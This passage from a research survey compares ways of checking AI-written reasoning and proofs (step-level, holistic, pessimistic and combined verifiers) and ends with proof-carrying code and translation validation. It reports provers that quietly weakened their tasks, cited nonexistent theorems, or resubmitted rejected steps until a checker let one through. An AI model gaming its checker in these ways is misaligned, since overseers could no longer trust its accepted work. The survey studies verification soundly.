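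It is less clear that the outgoing check is responsible. Removing it lowered PRO's F1 on the mathematics problems from 79.1 to 69.3 percent with one model, Qwen2.5-32B. But the forwards-only method has no outgoing check, and its results with the same model work out to 79.3 percent, so the complete PRO system did no better. Keeping the outgoing check but removing the final choice among suspected steps lowered F1 to 57.8 percent, below the 68.6 percent that PRO scored without any of its three additions. Later text seems to be useful evidence only if something else determines which step it counts against.

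PRO also suggests a way to use later text without letting it hide earlier errors. A step that fails the incoming check stays flagged regardless of later text, and the outgoing check can only make a step that passed more suspect. A generator therefore gains nothing by adding reassuring text after an error the incoming check has caught. The drawback is more false rejections, as the medical results show.

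### How small error rates compound

If a checker independently flags each sound step by mistake with probability *a*, and rejects any solution with a flagged step, a sound solution of *n* steps passes with probability (1 − *a*)^*n*. At a false-flag rate of 1 percent, the checker rejects most sound 100-step solutions.

| Sound steps wrongly flagged | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
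| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The pass rate depends almost entirely on *a* times *n*, so to keep the same pass rate, a trajectory ten times as long needs a checker that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step.

ARES has the same problem. Suppose each claim in a sound solution has support of 0.99 if the claim before it is among the premises, and 0 otherwise. The hundredth claim then scores 0.99^100, again about 0.37. A lower threshold would let it pass, but would also let through more wrong claims.

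These rejections mostly reduce *coverage*, the share of outputs that the checker accepts, and do little harm to the quality of what it accepts. For example, a checker that misses a fifth of wrong steps might review 1,000 solutions of 100 steps each, of which 800 are sound and 200 contain one wrong step. If it never flags a sound step, it accepts all 800 sound solutions and 40 flawed ones. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of sound steps, it accepts about 293 sound solutions and 15 flawed ones. About one accepted solution in 20 is flawed in both cases, because false flags reject sound and flawed solutions at about the same rate. The loss of coverage is still large, and it is greatest for long solutions, which people are least able to check themselves.

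Checking each step three times and going with the majority works best if the mistakes are independent. In that case, it would cut a 1 percent error rate to 0.03 percent, and 97 percent of sound 100-step solutions would pass. But repeated calls to a model are often not independent. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asked models to find planted errors in reasoning about images, five separate times per item. They identified contradictions every time but omissions in only 28.4 percent of calls. If every omission had been equally easy to find, about 81 percent would have been found at least once in five calls, but only 42 percent were. The models kept missing the same omissions, so more calls would not have helped much. False flags may cluster in the same way, although the study did not test this.

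### What the checker should see

You et al. propose three criteria for checking a step. Earlier errors should not affect the check, later steps should not affect it, and the checker should see every claim the step relies on. A judge that reads the whole chain meets only the third criterion. A checker that sees only the base claims meets the first two but often lacks a premise it needs. Wang et al. would dispute the criterion about later steps, but PRO's incoming check satisfies it.

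Showing the checker only the cited premises seems to meet all three criteria, but someone or something has to identify those premises. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a system in which a language model does this after reading everything before the step. The check is local, but choosing the premises for it still requires a long reading, and a mistake there can leave out a necessary premise or include a wrong one. It is safer to have the generator cite its premises and to reject a step when the citations are not enough, because this gives the generator a reason to cite properly.

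More context can make step checks worse. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) split model responses into steps and checked the facts in each one by web search. When they rewrote the steps to include the preceding context, all four of their measures got slightly worse, and F1 on one dataset fell from 0.880 to 0.837. This is only modest evidence about reasoning, because an inference cannot be checked without its premises, while a factual claim often can be checked alone. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes.

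The case for hiding how the generator arrived at its solution is stronger. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that writes proofs for open research problems. The researchers found that when a model verified a proof in the same session in which it wrote it, it tended to accept its own arguments, including the errors. Verifying in a separate call removed the shared context, but the same model still often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. *QED* gives no figures for either effect.

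In the final version of QED, the verifier sees only the original problem and the finished proof, not the prover's reasoning or failed attempts. It needs the original problem because some provers had quietly made the task easier, for instance by strengthening an assumption. It also checks citations against their sources, since models often cited theorems that did not exist or misstated real ones. A separate agent checks the logic line by line, because a single verifier given every task tended to miss critical issues.

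With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, QED accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts later confirmed all 17. A model can therefore check its own work well under these conditions, at least when it accepts so few proofs. But the sample is small, and a verifier that was wrong in 16 percent of its acceptances would still have a 5 percent chance of getting 17 right in a row. It is also unknown how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

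*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) reports that in an earlier study, independent reviewers working in a fresh session scored 4.0 F1 points higher than reviewers who continued the session that produced the work. Extra rounds of review lowered F1 from 0.376 to 0.303 because each round added false alarms faster than it found real errors.

A fresh session is not enough if the verifier is told what to conclude. In a pilot on three pieces of work, Song showed a verifier another reviewer's findings and the reasons for them. The verifier confirmed all 15 findings, and a third agent then accepted them all. This sample is too small to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that a checker should see the claim and its premises before it sees anyone's opinion of them, including the generator's own statement that the claim is confirmed.

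### What it takes to train a step checker

*On Learning Verifiers for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) uses learning theory to study how much data a learned checker needs. Its verifiers read a problem and the steps so far, and output yes or no on the latest step. The verifier runs on each prefix in turn, and its first "no" marks the first error. It only has to be right as long as the earlier steps are correct. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) uses almost the same definition and applies it to actions as well, such as checking whether an action is safe given the current plan. Both papers assume that a step can be judged from the problem and what comes before it.

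In the simplest setting, the learner gets random trajectories labelled as correct or with their first error marked. It picks any verifier, from a fixed set *H* of candidates, that agrees with all the labels. Balcan and colleagues show that

(1/ε) × (log |*H*| + log(1/δ))

trajectories are enough for the chosen verifier to be wrong on at most a share ε of new ones, with probability at least 1 − δ. A candidate with a higher error rate would have to get through every training example without a mistake, and with this many examples it is unlikely that any candidate does. For a million candidates, and ε and δ both at 0.05, about 340 labelled trajectories suffice.

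When *H* is infinite but has limited complexity, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the maximum number of steps. Going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 raises that part of the bound by about 10 percent. The bound therefore grows slowly as trajectories get longer, but it assumes that *H* contains a perfect verifier and that someone has labelled the first error correctly.

It also assumes that new trajectories come from the same source as the training examples, which is no longer true once the generator responds to the checker. If the generator is told that step 7 was rejected, it can change that step and try again until something passes. If a checker accepts each flawed attempt with an independent probability of 1 percent, the chance that it accepts at least one in 100 is about 63 percent. The new attempts may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the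 1 percent rate no longer holds.

Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger, "trustable" verifier, which on most problems must reject every faulty trajectory, however the generator produced it. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the learner sees all of them, the formula above still holds for a finite *H*. The learner makes its own negative examples by changing one step in each correct solution. However, such a verifier also rejects valid steps that are not in the reference solutions. With one reference solution per problem, a program could use the verifier to write the solution by proposing every possible step, keeping the one that passes, and repeating.

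Most problems have many correct solutions, and a learner sees only a few. One safe method is to accept a trajectory only if every candidate verifier in *H* that fits the examples would accept it. This never lets a faulty trajectory through if *H* contains the perfect verifier, but the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to |*H*| rather than to its logarithm. Balcan and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this growth in general. For some sets of a million candidates, even 250,000 correct trajectories are too few to learn a verifier that accepts half of the correct solutions and reliably rejects all the faulty ones.

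The number of examples needed falls sharply when the candidates have a suitable structure. Suppose there are *n* possible axioms, each candidate allows a different subset of them, and a trajectory is correct if it uses only allowed axioms. There are 2^*n* candidates, but the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to *n*, because every axiom in a correct trajectory must be allowed.

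## Which catches more errors, local checking or judgment of the whole?

Several studies have given the same solutions to verifiers that check piece by piece and to verifiers that judge the whole. Piecewise checking usually catches more errors, especially missing premises, but it often takes many more model calls or wrongly rejects more work. Most of these piecewise verifiers can also see the rest of the solution, so the studies test whether focusing on one piece at a time helps, and are weaker evidence about strictly local checks.

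### How Theoria exposes hidden premises

Theoria, the system that Saldivar and Slivinski built, starts with an answer that a solver model has written in ordinary prose. Another model rewrites it as a series of states. Each state lists what the solution has established so far, headed by the answer, which begins as "ANSWER = ?". Every change from one state to the next needs one of three justifications:

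- a citation of a real theorem, definition or law that supports the whole change
- a computation, which a judge redoes from scratch
- a fact given in the problem, which the problem must state outright and not merely imply

A step passes only if its justification allows every change the step makes. Any premise that the justification relies on must have entered the state through an earlier justified step.

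This rule is meant to expose hidden premises, which are assumptions that a step needs but nothing in the solution supports. Suppose the tank problem had not said that the tank starts empty. A solution that divides 240 by the correct rate of 8 would need this assumption, and a reader might supply it without noticing. In Theoria, "the tank starts empty" has to appear in a state before the division, and none of the three justifications would support it. If it does not appear, the division lacks a premise. A careful judge would reject the solution in either case.

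In Theoria, separate model judges check the initial state and each step, with different instructions for each type of justification. The judges see the full proof as well as the step. A filter overrules pedantic objections, and the system can add a standard convention as an explicit premise if a published source supports it. If a solution still fails after a limited number of repairs, Theoria gives no answer.

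### Proofs with one planted error

Saldivar and Slivinski predicted that the format would help with hidden premises and fabricated citations. They expected no advantage for wrong arithmetic or misapplied theorems, which are just as visible in ordinary prose. To test this, they generated 95 proofs in 15 fields and planted one error in each proof. GPT-5.5 with web search judged the proofs step by step in one condition and as a whole, in a single call, in the other.

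| Planted error | Caught by Theoria's judges | Caught by the holistic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 29 of 32 (90.6%) | 20 of 32 (62.5%) |
| Fabricated citation | 20 of 20 (100%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 (93%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Arithmetic error | 19 of 20 (95%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 (100%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| All | 90 of 95 (94.7%) | 79 of 95 (83.2%) |

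Theoria's judges caught 12 flawed proofs that the holistic judge missed, and the holistic judge caught one that they missed. If the two methods were equally good, a split this favourable to Theoria would occur about 0.2 percent of the time. Hidden premises account for nine of the proofs in Theoria's lead of 11. Fabricated citations account for the other two, which are too few to establish an advantage for that type of error. The overall gap depends on how many hidden premises the researchers chose to plant.

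In a smaller test on 24 flawed proofs that the researchers wrote by hand, Theoria's judges caught all 24 and the holistic judge missed two, both of which had hidden premises. Neither method rejected any of six sound proofs, but six is too few to estimate a false rejection rate.

Holistic judges may miss hidden premises because they fill in the gaps themselves. *LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example in which a model concluded that a system was "controlled" because it was "operational" and had "dispensers", but left out the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, while every language-model evaluator passed it. The missing rule was available elsewhere in the problem, so the conclusion looked reasonable.

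An important weakness of the comparison is that the holistic judge made one call per proof, while Theoria made at least one per step. Saldivar and Slivinski argue that using the same model in both conditions isolates the effect of the format, but the number of calls and the instructions also differed. A holistic judge with ten attempts might also have found some of the hidden premises.

The pattern across error types is some evidence that the format matters, because extra calls alone should help with every type. However, the holistic judge had already caught 41 of the 43 proofs with arithmetic errors, circular reasoning or misapplied theorems, so any other method could have caught at most two more.

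### Ordinary expert problems

The advantage disappeared on ordinary problems. Saldivar and Slivinski ran Theoria on 185 questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam. The solver, which could search the web, answered 155 correctly (83.8 percent). Theoria accepted 105 answers (56.8 percent coverage), and 96 of those matched the answer key (91.4 percent). It declined the other 80, including 58 that were correct.

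For comparison, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 each gave every answer a single confidence score. Of the 105 answers each model scored highest, 97 were correct for Opus and 98 for GPT-5.5. The small differences between these results and the step-by-step method's could easily be due to chance, so that method showed no clear advantage in precision at the same coverage.

In practice, nobody would know in advance to stop at 105. When the researchers instead told Opus to abstain unless it was highly confident, it accepted 148 answers, and 134 were correct (90.5 percent). Opus therefore gave 38 more correct answers than Theoria and five more wrong ones. Theoria is the better choice only if a wrong answer is much worse than a missing one.

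Some of Theoria's nine errors may be faults in the answer key. A panel of four AI judges sided clearly with the key on one and with Theoria on two, and found the other six ambiguous. The holistic judges' errors did not get the same review, so the answer key is still the fairer basis for comparison.

Theoria was also precise on 65 graduate-level science questions from another benchmark, GPQA Diamond, where 33 of the 34 answers it accepted were correct. But it declined 26 correct answers because their reasoning did not fit the format. In organic chemistry, it accepted only seven of 22 answers.

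The two experiments measure different things, which may explain why only the first favours Theoria. A solution with a hidden premise can still reach the right answer, so overlooking the premise does not lower a judge's score when researchers grade only answers.

### Splitting a proof is not enough

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on whether extra calls explain the advantage. In its system, a model rewrites a proof as modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each module separately, assuming the results cited in that module are correct. A final call reviews the reported errors against the original solution, dismisses false alarms and can add errors that the module checks missed.

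The researchers tested the system with GPT-5.4 mini on 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems. They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, and compared each version with a model that judged the whole solution in one call.

| Version | Result compared with judging the whole solution |
|---|---|
| Full system | Better balance of errors found and false alarms |
| Rewritten proof, judged in one call | Better, but not as good as the full system |
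| Original steps, one call each, with the whole solution shown | Needed about 56 calls per solution to find as many errors as one whole-solution call |
| Original steps, one call each, shown alone | Worse than showing the whole solution |
| Rewritten modules, without the final review | Worse |

The version that checked the original steps made about as many calls as the full system, 9.3 per solution compared with 9.9 module checks, so splitting a solution into many calls does not explain the gain. Rewriting the solution with stated premises helped even when a single call judged the result. This supports Saldivar and Slivinski's view that the format matters, although the two systems use different formats. The final review was also essential, so the best version combined local checks with a judgment of the whole.

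Barkallah and colleagues also used proofs from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research. Referees had found 24 errors in the 16 AI-written proofs. With GPT-5.5, one run of the system found 66 percent of these errors, and whole-proof judging found 54 percent. About three-quarters of the errors each method reported were real. Repeating the module checks raised the system's share to 71 percent, while rerunning the whole-proof judge found almost nothing new. The first-run gap is only about three errors, so this is weak evidence by itself.

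Neither method was close to reliable on longer texts. In 100 research papers with mistakes that their authors later corrected, both methods missed roughly 40 percent of the known errors even after eight runs.

### Rejecting a proof if any check finds an error

Repeated checks help only if the rule for combining them suits the task. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reject a proof as soon as any check finds an error. They tried three variants:

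- The simple variant checks the whole proof several times.
- The vertical variant splits the proof into chunks of a few lines and checks each chunk once.
- The progressive variant checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops when it finds an error.

With *n* rounds, the progressive variant makes at most 2^*n* − 1 checks. Obvious errors take few checks to find, because the first reading usually catches them, and only proofs that pass are checked more closely. In the vertical and progressive variants, each chunk checker also sees the whole proof.

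Majority voting works badly here because a single check often misses a real error. Suppose each check rejects 40 percent of flawed proofs and 5 percent of sound ones, and the checks make mistakes independently.

| | One check | Majority of three | Any of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proofs rejected | 40% | 35% | 78% |
| Sound proofs rejected | 5% | 0.7% | 14% |

If most checks miss the error, a majority vote will usually miss it too. A pessimistic rule, which rejects the reasoning if any check reports an error, needs only one check to succeed. But it also accumulates false alarms, so it works well only with a model that rarely reports errors that aren't there. In Huang and colleagues' tests, majority voting barely changed performance, while the pessimistic rule kept improving it as the number of checks grew.

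The main benchmark, IMO-GradingBench, has 1,000 human-graded solutions to Olympiad-level problems, and a solution counts as correct only if it earned full marks. With a single check of the whole proof, GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7 percent of the correct solutions and caught about 66 percent of the flawed ones. With the progressive method, it accepted 85.0 percent and caught 81.6 percent.

The researchers also compared costs for GPT-5-mini by counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They gave input tokens less weight because they are cheaper. Balanced F1 combines the share of correct proofs accepted with the share of flawed proofs caught.

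| Method | Balanced F1 | Weighted tokens per proof | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole-proof check | 0.78 | 2,976 | $0.006 |
| Twelve whole-proof checks | 0.87 | 35,676 | $0.071 |
| Progressive, up to three rounds | 0.85 | 7,147 | $0.014 |

With GPT-5-mini, twelve readings of the whole proof did slightly better than the progressive method but used five times as many tokens, so the benefit of looking at smaller pieces was mostly efficiency. With a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the progressive method did slightly better than twelve readings (0.79 against 0.77) and used less than a third of the tokens.

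The progressive method may also reject fewer sound proofs than these figures suggest. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5-mini rejected a proof that the benchmark counted as correct. In ten, the model had found a critical error that the human graders missed. Six objections concerned minor errors, and four were baseless. For Gemini 3 Pro Preview, eight of ten apparent false rejections identified critical errors. But 18 of the 20 objections reviewed from the weaker Qwen model were baseless.

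This review was one-sided because the researchers did not look for similar labelling mistakes among the proofs the method accepted. It still suggests that strict checking can look worse than it is when the people who wrote the reference labels missed errors.

### Twenty-one research-level proofs

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tests a proof-checking agent on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof's first set of problems. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid. The agent rewrites each step in more detail and lists what that step depends on, separating claims made in the proof from outside results. Every outside result needs a proof or a precise source. The agent accepts a proof only if it can verify every step, and it rejects a proof if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive attempts.

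The table gives averages over three trials. A method had to locate the flaw in an invalid proof as well as reject it.

| Method | Valid proofs passed (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 in the Codex agent, whole proof | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 in the Codex agent, sentence by sentence | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Sun's step-level agent | 8.0 | 10.0 |

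The step-level agent caught all 10 invalid proofs, while the whole-proof methods caught about eight. But it failed to pass three valid proofs, so it judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly overall, the same as plain sentence-by-sentence reading. All three depended on conventions that specialists leave unstated. Two of them divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which experts in the area assume are positive although the stated condition allows zeros. The agent's objection was correct by the general definition, but the proofs were acceptable to their intended readers.

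The sample is too small to rank the methods. The agent caught only about two more invalid proofs than the whole-proof methods did, and if two equally good methods disagreed on two proofs, the same method would be right on both half the time. An agent that missed a quarter of flawed proofs would also catch 10 out of 10 about 6 percent of the time. When Sun ran the agent ten more times on a shortened version of one of the hardest invalid proofs, it accepted the proof once.

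The wording of the request may matter as much as the method. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun used a single prompt that asked it to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" instead of asking whether each proof was correct. The model did better than the step-level agent, but Sun suspects that it had learned from published discussions of the First Proof problems, which would make the result uninformative.

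### What each approach finds, and what combining them gains

Local checking is most useful when a step doesn't follow from what is offered to support it, for example because a premise is missing or the solution treats a lemma as proving more than it does. Barkallah and colleagues describe an Olympiad proof that first showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. This mistake is easy to overlook in a long proof, but obvious when the lemma is read alongside the result it cites.

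Other failures appear only when a verifier looks at the whole. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) altered one step or passage in the work of AI agents that search for information and write reports, then tested whether a judge scored the original higher. When the altered part was a reasoning step, GPT-5.4 scored the original higher 37.1 percent of the time when judging whole trajectories and 55.7 percent when judging single steps. Judging the whole text was still better suited to detecting reports that drifted off topic and agents that summarised their findings without noticing what was missing.

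That study probably overestimates the advantage of judging single steps. The step-level judge was given the altered step and did not have to find it. Ties also counted as failures, and a small change can easily leave a long trajectory's score unchanged.

A solution can also fail its purpose without containing a wrong step. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined solutions to science problems that reach the correct answer by a shortcut, such as numerical trial and error, instead of the analysis the problem is meant to test. A step checker passed every step in 14.7 percent of the shortcut solutions. It also flagged 53.0 percent of the honest solutions for errors in individual steps, so a flag was a poor sign of a shortcut.

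If the approaches miss different errors, combining them should help. Saldivar and Slivinski tested this on the 185 expert problems by comparing Theoria's verdicts with those of the two holistic judges. Each judge accepted the 105 answers it scored highest.

| Accept an answer if | Answers accepted | Correct | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoria accepts it | 105 | 91.4% | 56.8% |
| Theoria and Opus accept it | 77 | 96.1% | 41.6% |
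| Theoria and GPT-5.5 accept it | 86 | 95.3% | 46.5% |
| All three accept it | 67 | 97.0% | 36.2% |
| At least two accept it | 109 | 93.6% | 58.9% |
| Any of them accepts it | 140 | 89.3% | 75.7% |

Requiring Theoria and one holistic judge to agree cut the share of wrong answers from about 9 percent to between 4 and 5 percent, but it also reduced the number of accepted answers by 19 to 28. The two-out-of-three rule kept coverage high but was hardly more precise than GPT-5.5 alone, which had a precision of 93.3 percent.

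Saldivar and Slivinski attribute the gain to the difference between the methods. Of the 14 problems where Theoria or Opus accepted a wrong answer, both did so on only two. The overlap was four out of 11 for Theoria and GPT-5.5, but it was the same for Opus and GPT-5.5, which both judged the whole solution. The totals in the table imply that Opus and GPT-5.5 agreed on about 80 answers and that about 95 percent of those were correct, which is close to what either achieved together with Theoria. Most of the gain may therefore come from adding a different verifier, whether or not it checks step by step.

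## How can code be checked without trusting whoever produced it?

In all the comparisons so far, a language model made the judgment, whether it looked at one step or the whole text. Programming-language researchers have built checkers that need no learned judgment. These checkers help decide whether to run a program that a stranger wrote, a problem much like overseeing AI reasoning. The recipient cannot tell whether thousands of machine instructions are safe by reading them, and has no reason to take the author's word for it. *Proof-carrying code* requires the author to send a proof that the program is safe with the program itself. *Translation validation* separately checks each translation a compiler makes from source code to machine code, so nobody has to prove that the compiler is correct.

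### A proof that travels with the program

An operating system can run faster if applications may install small pieces of code in its core, but a single bad memory access there can damage everything else on the machine. One defence is to check each memory access while the code runs, which slows it down. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, moved the whole check to the moment before the code first runs:

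1. The recipient publishes a *safety policy*. It states what the code may do, such as which memory addresses it may read, which logical rules a proof may use, and what the recipient promises will be true when the code starts.
2. A program called a *verification-condition generator* turns the code into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy.
3. The producer finds a proof of the formula, by any method, and sends it with the code.
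4. The recipient computes the formula again from the code that arrived, and a small checker tests whether the proof establishes that formula.

The policy is the specification and the proof is the certificate. As with Lean, the recipient can ignore bugs in the software that finds the proof, but must trust the generator, the rules and the checker.

As Necula (1997) explains in *Proof-Carrying Code*, the producer and the recipient both compute the formula, the producer to know what to prove and the recipient to check that the proof belongs to this code. This also protects against tampering. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula will usually change and the proof will no longer fit. If someone alters both the code and the proof and the proof still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy. A digital signature offers less protection because it shows only who sent the code, and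 a trusted sender can sign an unsafe program.

Necula and Lee use an imaginary processor to show that code is safe if its formula is true. This processor behaves like the real one, except that it gets stuck at any instruction that would break the policy. They prove that if the formula has a proof, a program that starts under the promised conditions never gets stuck. The real processor doesn't check instructions against the policy, but it runs the program the same way because every check would have succeeded.

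### Summing an array

Necula and Lee (1998), in *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler*, work through a program that adds up an array of *n* integers. Stripped of machine detail, it does the following:

1. Set *s* = 0 and *i* = 0.
2. If *i* ≥ *n*, stop and return *s*.
3. Read the number at address *a* + 4*i* and add it to *s*.
4. Add 1 to *i* and go back to line 2.

The array starts at address *a*, and each integer takes up four bytes. The policy allows the program to read only from inside the array, so only line 3 could break it.

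The loop is a difficulty for the generator, because *n* can be any size and the generator cannot go through every pass. The producer therefore has to supply a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true each time the program reaches line 2. Here it is enough to say that *i* ≥ 0 (the full version adds that *s* is an integer). Leaving types aside, the formula then has three parts:

| What the producer must prove | Formula |
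|---|---|
| The invariant is true at the start | 0 ≥ 0 |
| The read is safe on any pass | If *i* ≥ 0 and *i* < *n*, then *a* + 4*i* is safe to read |
| The invariant is still true after any pass | If *i* ≥ 0 and *i* < *n*, then *i* + 1 ≥ 0 |

The condition *i* < *n* holds at line 3 because the program gets there only when the stopping test on line 2 fails. The first and third parts follow by arithmetic. For the second, the proof cites the policy's rule that reading *a* + 4*i* is safe if *a* is the start of an array of length *n*, *i* ≥ 0 and *i* < *n*, and shows that these conditions hold. By induction, as with the steps of an argument, these three small checks cover a loop of any length.

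The recipient does not have to trust the invariant. If the producer had claimed that *i* ≥ 5, the first part would be 0 ≥ 5, which is false. A true but useless invariant, such as 0 = 0, would make the second part impossible to prove, because nothing would rule out a negative *i*. A bad invariant can therefore get safe code rejected, but it cannot get unsafe code accepted. The proof also fails when the code itself is unsafe. If line 2 stopped only when *i* > *n*, the second part would also have to cover *i* = *n*, one place past the end of the array, and the rule would not apply.

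Necula and Lee's compiler, Touchstone, generated its own invariants. It removed the usual run-time test that an index is within bounds only after establishing that the test could never fail, so it already had the facts the proof needed. On eight test programs, the proofs were on average 2.5 times the size of the machine code, and the invariants and other annotations added another 30 percent. Touchstone left some run-time tests in two of the programs, where the indices depended on the contents of other data. A producer who cannot find a proof can always add a run-time test, which makes the formula easier to prove but slows the program.

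### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee first tried proof-carrying code on packet filters, small programs that decide which incoming network packets an application receives. Their policy let a filter read the packet and both read and write a small scratch area of memory. It allowed only forward jumps, which guarantees that a filter finishes. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, the human-readable form of machine code.

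| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.8 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.1 ms |
| Packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.4 ms |
| Packets to one TCP port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.7 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Finding a proof took five to ten seconds when the theorem prover worked without help, thousands of times longer than checking it. The checker was about five pages of C.

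The filters ran about ten times as fast as standard filters, which an interpreter runs while checking each memory access, and about 25 percent faster than filters with run-time checks inserted into the machine code. The recipient has to check the proof only once. For the TCP filter, the time saved over the standard filter made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets, or little more than a second of traffic on the network that Necula and Lee recorded. Against the filter with inserted checks, this took 28,000 packets.

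These were easy cases, with at most 47 instructions and no loops. Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction routine with a loop, but they had to write the loop invariant by hand. They considered invariants the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. They also warned that proofs could in principle grow exponentially with program size, although none of theirs did.

### Shrinking the trusted base

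A recipient still has to trust the verification-condition generator, and a bug in it would lead the producer to prove the wrong formula and the recipient to check it. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that the generator in one later implementation was 23,000 lines of C. It had to handle the machine's instructions, the rules for reasoning about them and the conventions for calling functions.

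Appel's alternative replaces the generator with definitions, written in logic, of what each machine instruction does to the registers and memory. The recipient writes these definitions and builds the policy into them. The definition of a read, for example, includes the condition that the address is readable, so an instruction that reads a forbidden address has no next state. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. The producer has to prove this about the sequence of numbers that makes up the program.

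The proof then has to cover every assumption that used to be built into the generator. Earlier systems had built-in rules about data types, such as the rule that a pointer to a pair of integers leads to two readable addresses. Appel and Felty showed how the producer can prove such rules as lemmas, so the recipient no longer needs to trust them. A producer can also use a new programming language without asking the recipient to change the policy.

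Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, measured how small the trusted base could get.

| System | Lines to trust |
|---|---|
| Java virtual machines, which run Java programs | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| SpecialJ, an earlier proof-carrying system for Java | 36,000 |
| Foundational proof-carrying code | Under 2,700 |

They cite a finding that the first web browsers to run Java had about one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, SpecialJ's trusted base would contain about 12 bugs and their own about one. This is only a rough guide, since some code gets far more scrutiny than other code. Their trusted base is also short enough, at 2,700 lines, for one person to read closely.

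Only 803 of those lines are the checker. The other 1,865 specify what the proof should show, mostly by describing the Sparc processor, so the specification makes up about 70 percent of what the recipient has to trust. The proofs are much longer than the checker and specification combined. One sample, a set of lemmas for use in later proofs, ran to 287,285 lines when written out in full, though the checker processed it in about ten seconds.

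### Java's stack maps

Java virtual machines use a simpler relative of proof-carrying code. Before running a program, they verify that it uses each value according to its type and never, for instance, treats a number as a reference to an object. This requires knowing the type of every variable at every point in the program, which is difficult where several paths through the code meet, as at the top of a loop. The original verifier worked out the types there by going over the code repeatedly until the inferred types stopped changing.

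Since Java 6, compilers have recorded the types at these meeting points in a table called a *stack map*. The verifier starts from the recorded types when it checks the next stretch of code, and it confirms that every path into a meeting point agrees with them. It therefore needs only one pass through the code. A wrong stack map leads to rejection, just as a wrong loop invariant does.

Compilers can produce stack maps automatically because the maps record so little. For the array program, the map at line 2 would record that *a* is an array of integers and that *s* and *i* are integers. It could not record that *i* ≥ 0. Java's types cannot express that an index is within bounds, as Necula and Lee pointed out in 1996, so the virtual machine has to check this while the program runs.

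### Checking each translation

Proof-carrying code usually establishes that a program does no harm. Translation validation aims to establish the stronger property that the compiler's output does what the source program says. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed it in *Translation Validation* (1998) because proving a compiler correct is extremely hard, and even a minor revision to the compiler means redoing the proof. Their validator compares the source and target programs after each run of the compiler, regardless of how the compiler got from one to the other. It produces either a proof, which a simple checker then confirms, or a counterexample in which the two programs behave differently.

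Their example is a countdown program in SIGNAL, a language for systems that react to inputs tick by tick. The source program has a rule for each tick:

- If the previous output was 1 or less, read a new number and output it.
- Otherwise, output the previous output minus 1.

The previous output counts as 1 at the start. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the program outputs 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. The compiler turns this into a C function that runs again and again:

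1. Set *ready* to true if *previous* ≤ 1, and to false otherwise.
2. If *ready* is true, read a new number into *input*.
3. If *ready* is true, set *output* to *input*. Otherwise set it to *previous* − 1.
4. Write *output*.
5. Set *previous* to *output*.

The target takes several steps for each tick of the source, and its variable *input* keeps an old value on ticks when the source has no input, so the two programs do not match state by state. A *simulation relation* specifies which target states correspond to which source states. Here, the validator compares the programs only when the target is about to execute line 5. At that point, *output* and *previous* must have the same values as in the source. The value of *input* must also match if *ready* is true, but *input* counts as absent if *ready* is false.

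| Tick | Source: input, previous, output | Target at line 5: *input*, *ready*, *previous*, *output* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 3 | 3, true, 1, 3 |
| 2 | none, 3, 2 | 3, false, 3, 2 |
| 3 | none, 2, 1 | 3, false, 2, 1 |
| 4 | 5, 1, 5 | 5, true, 1, 5 |

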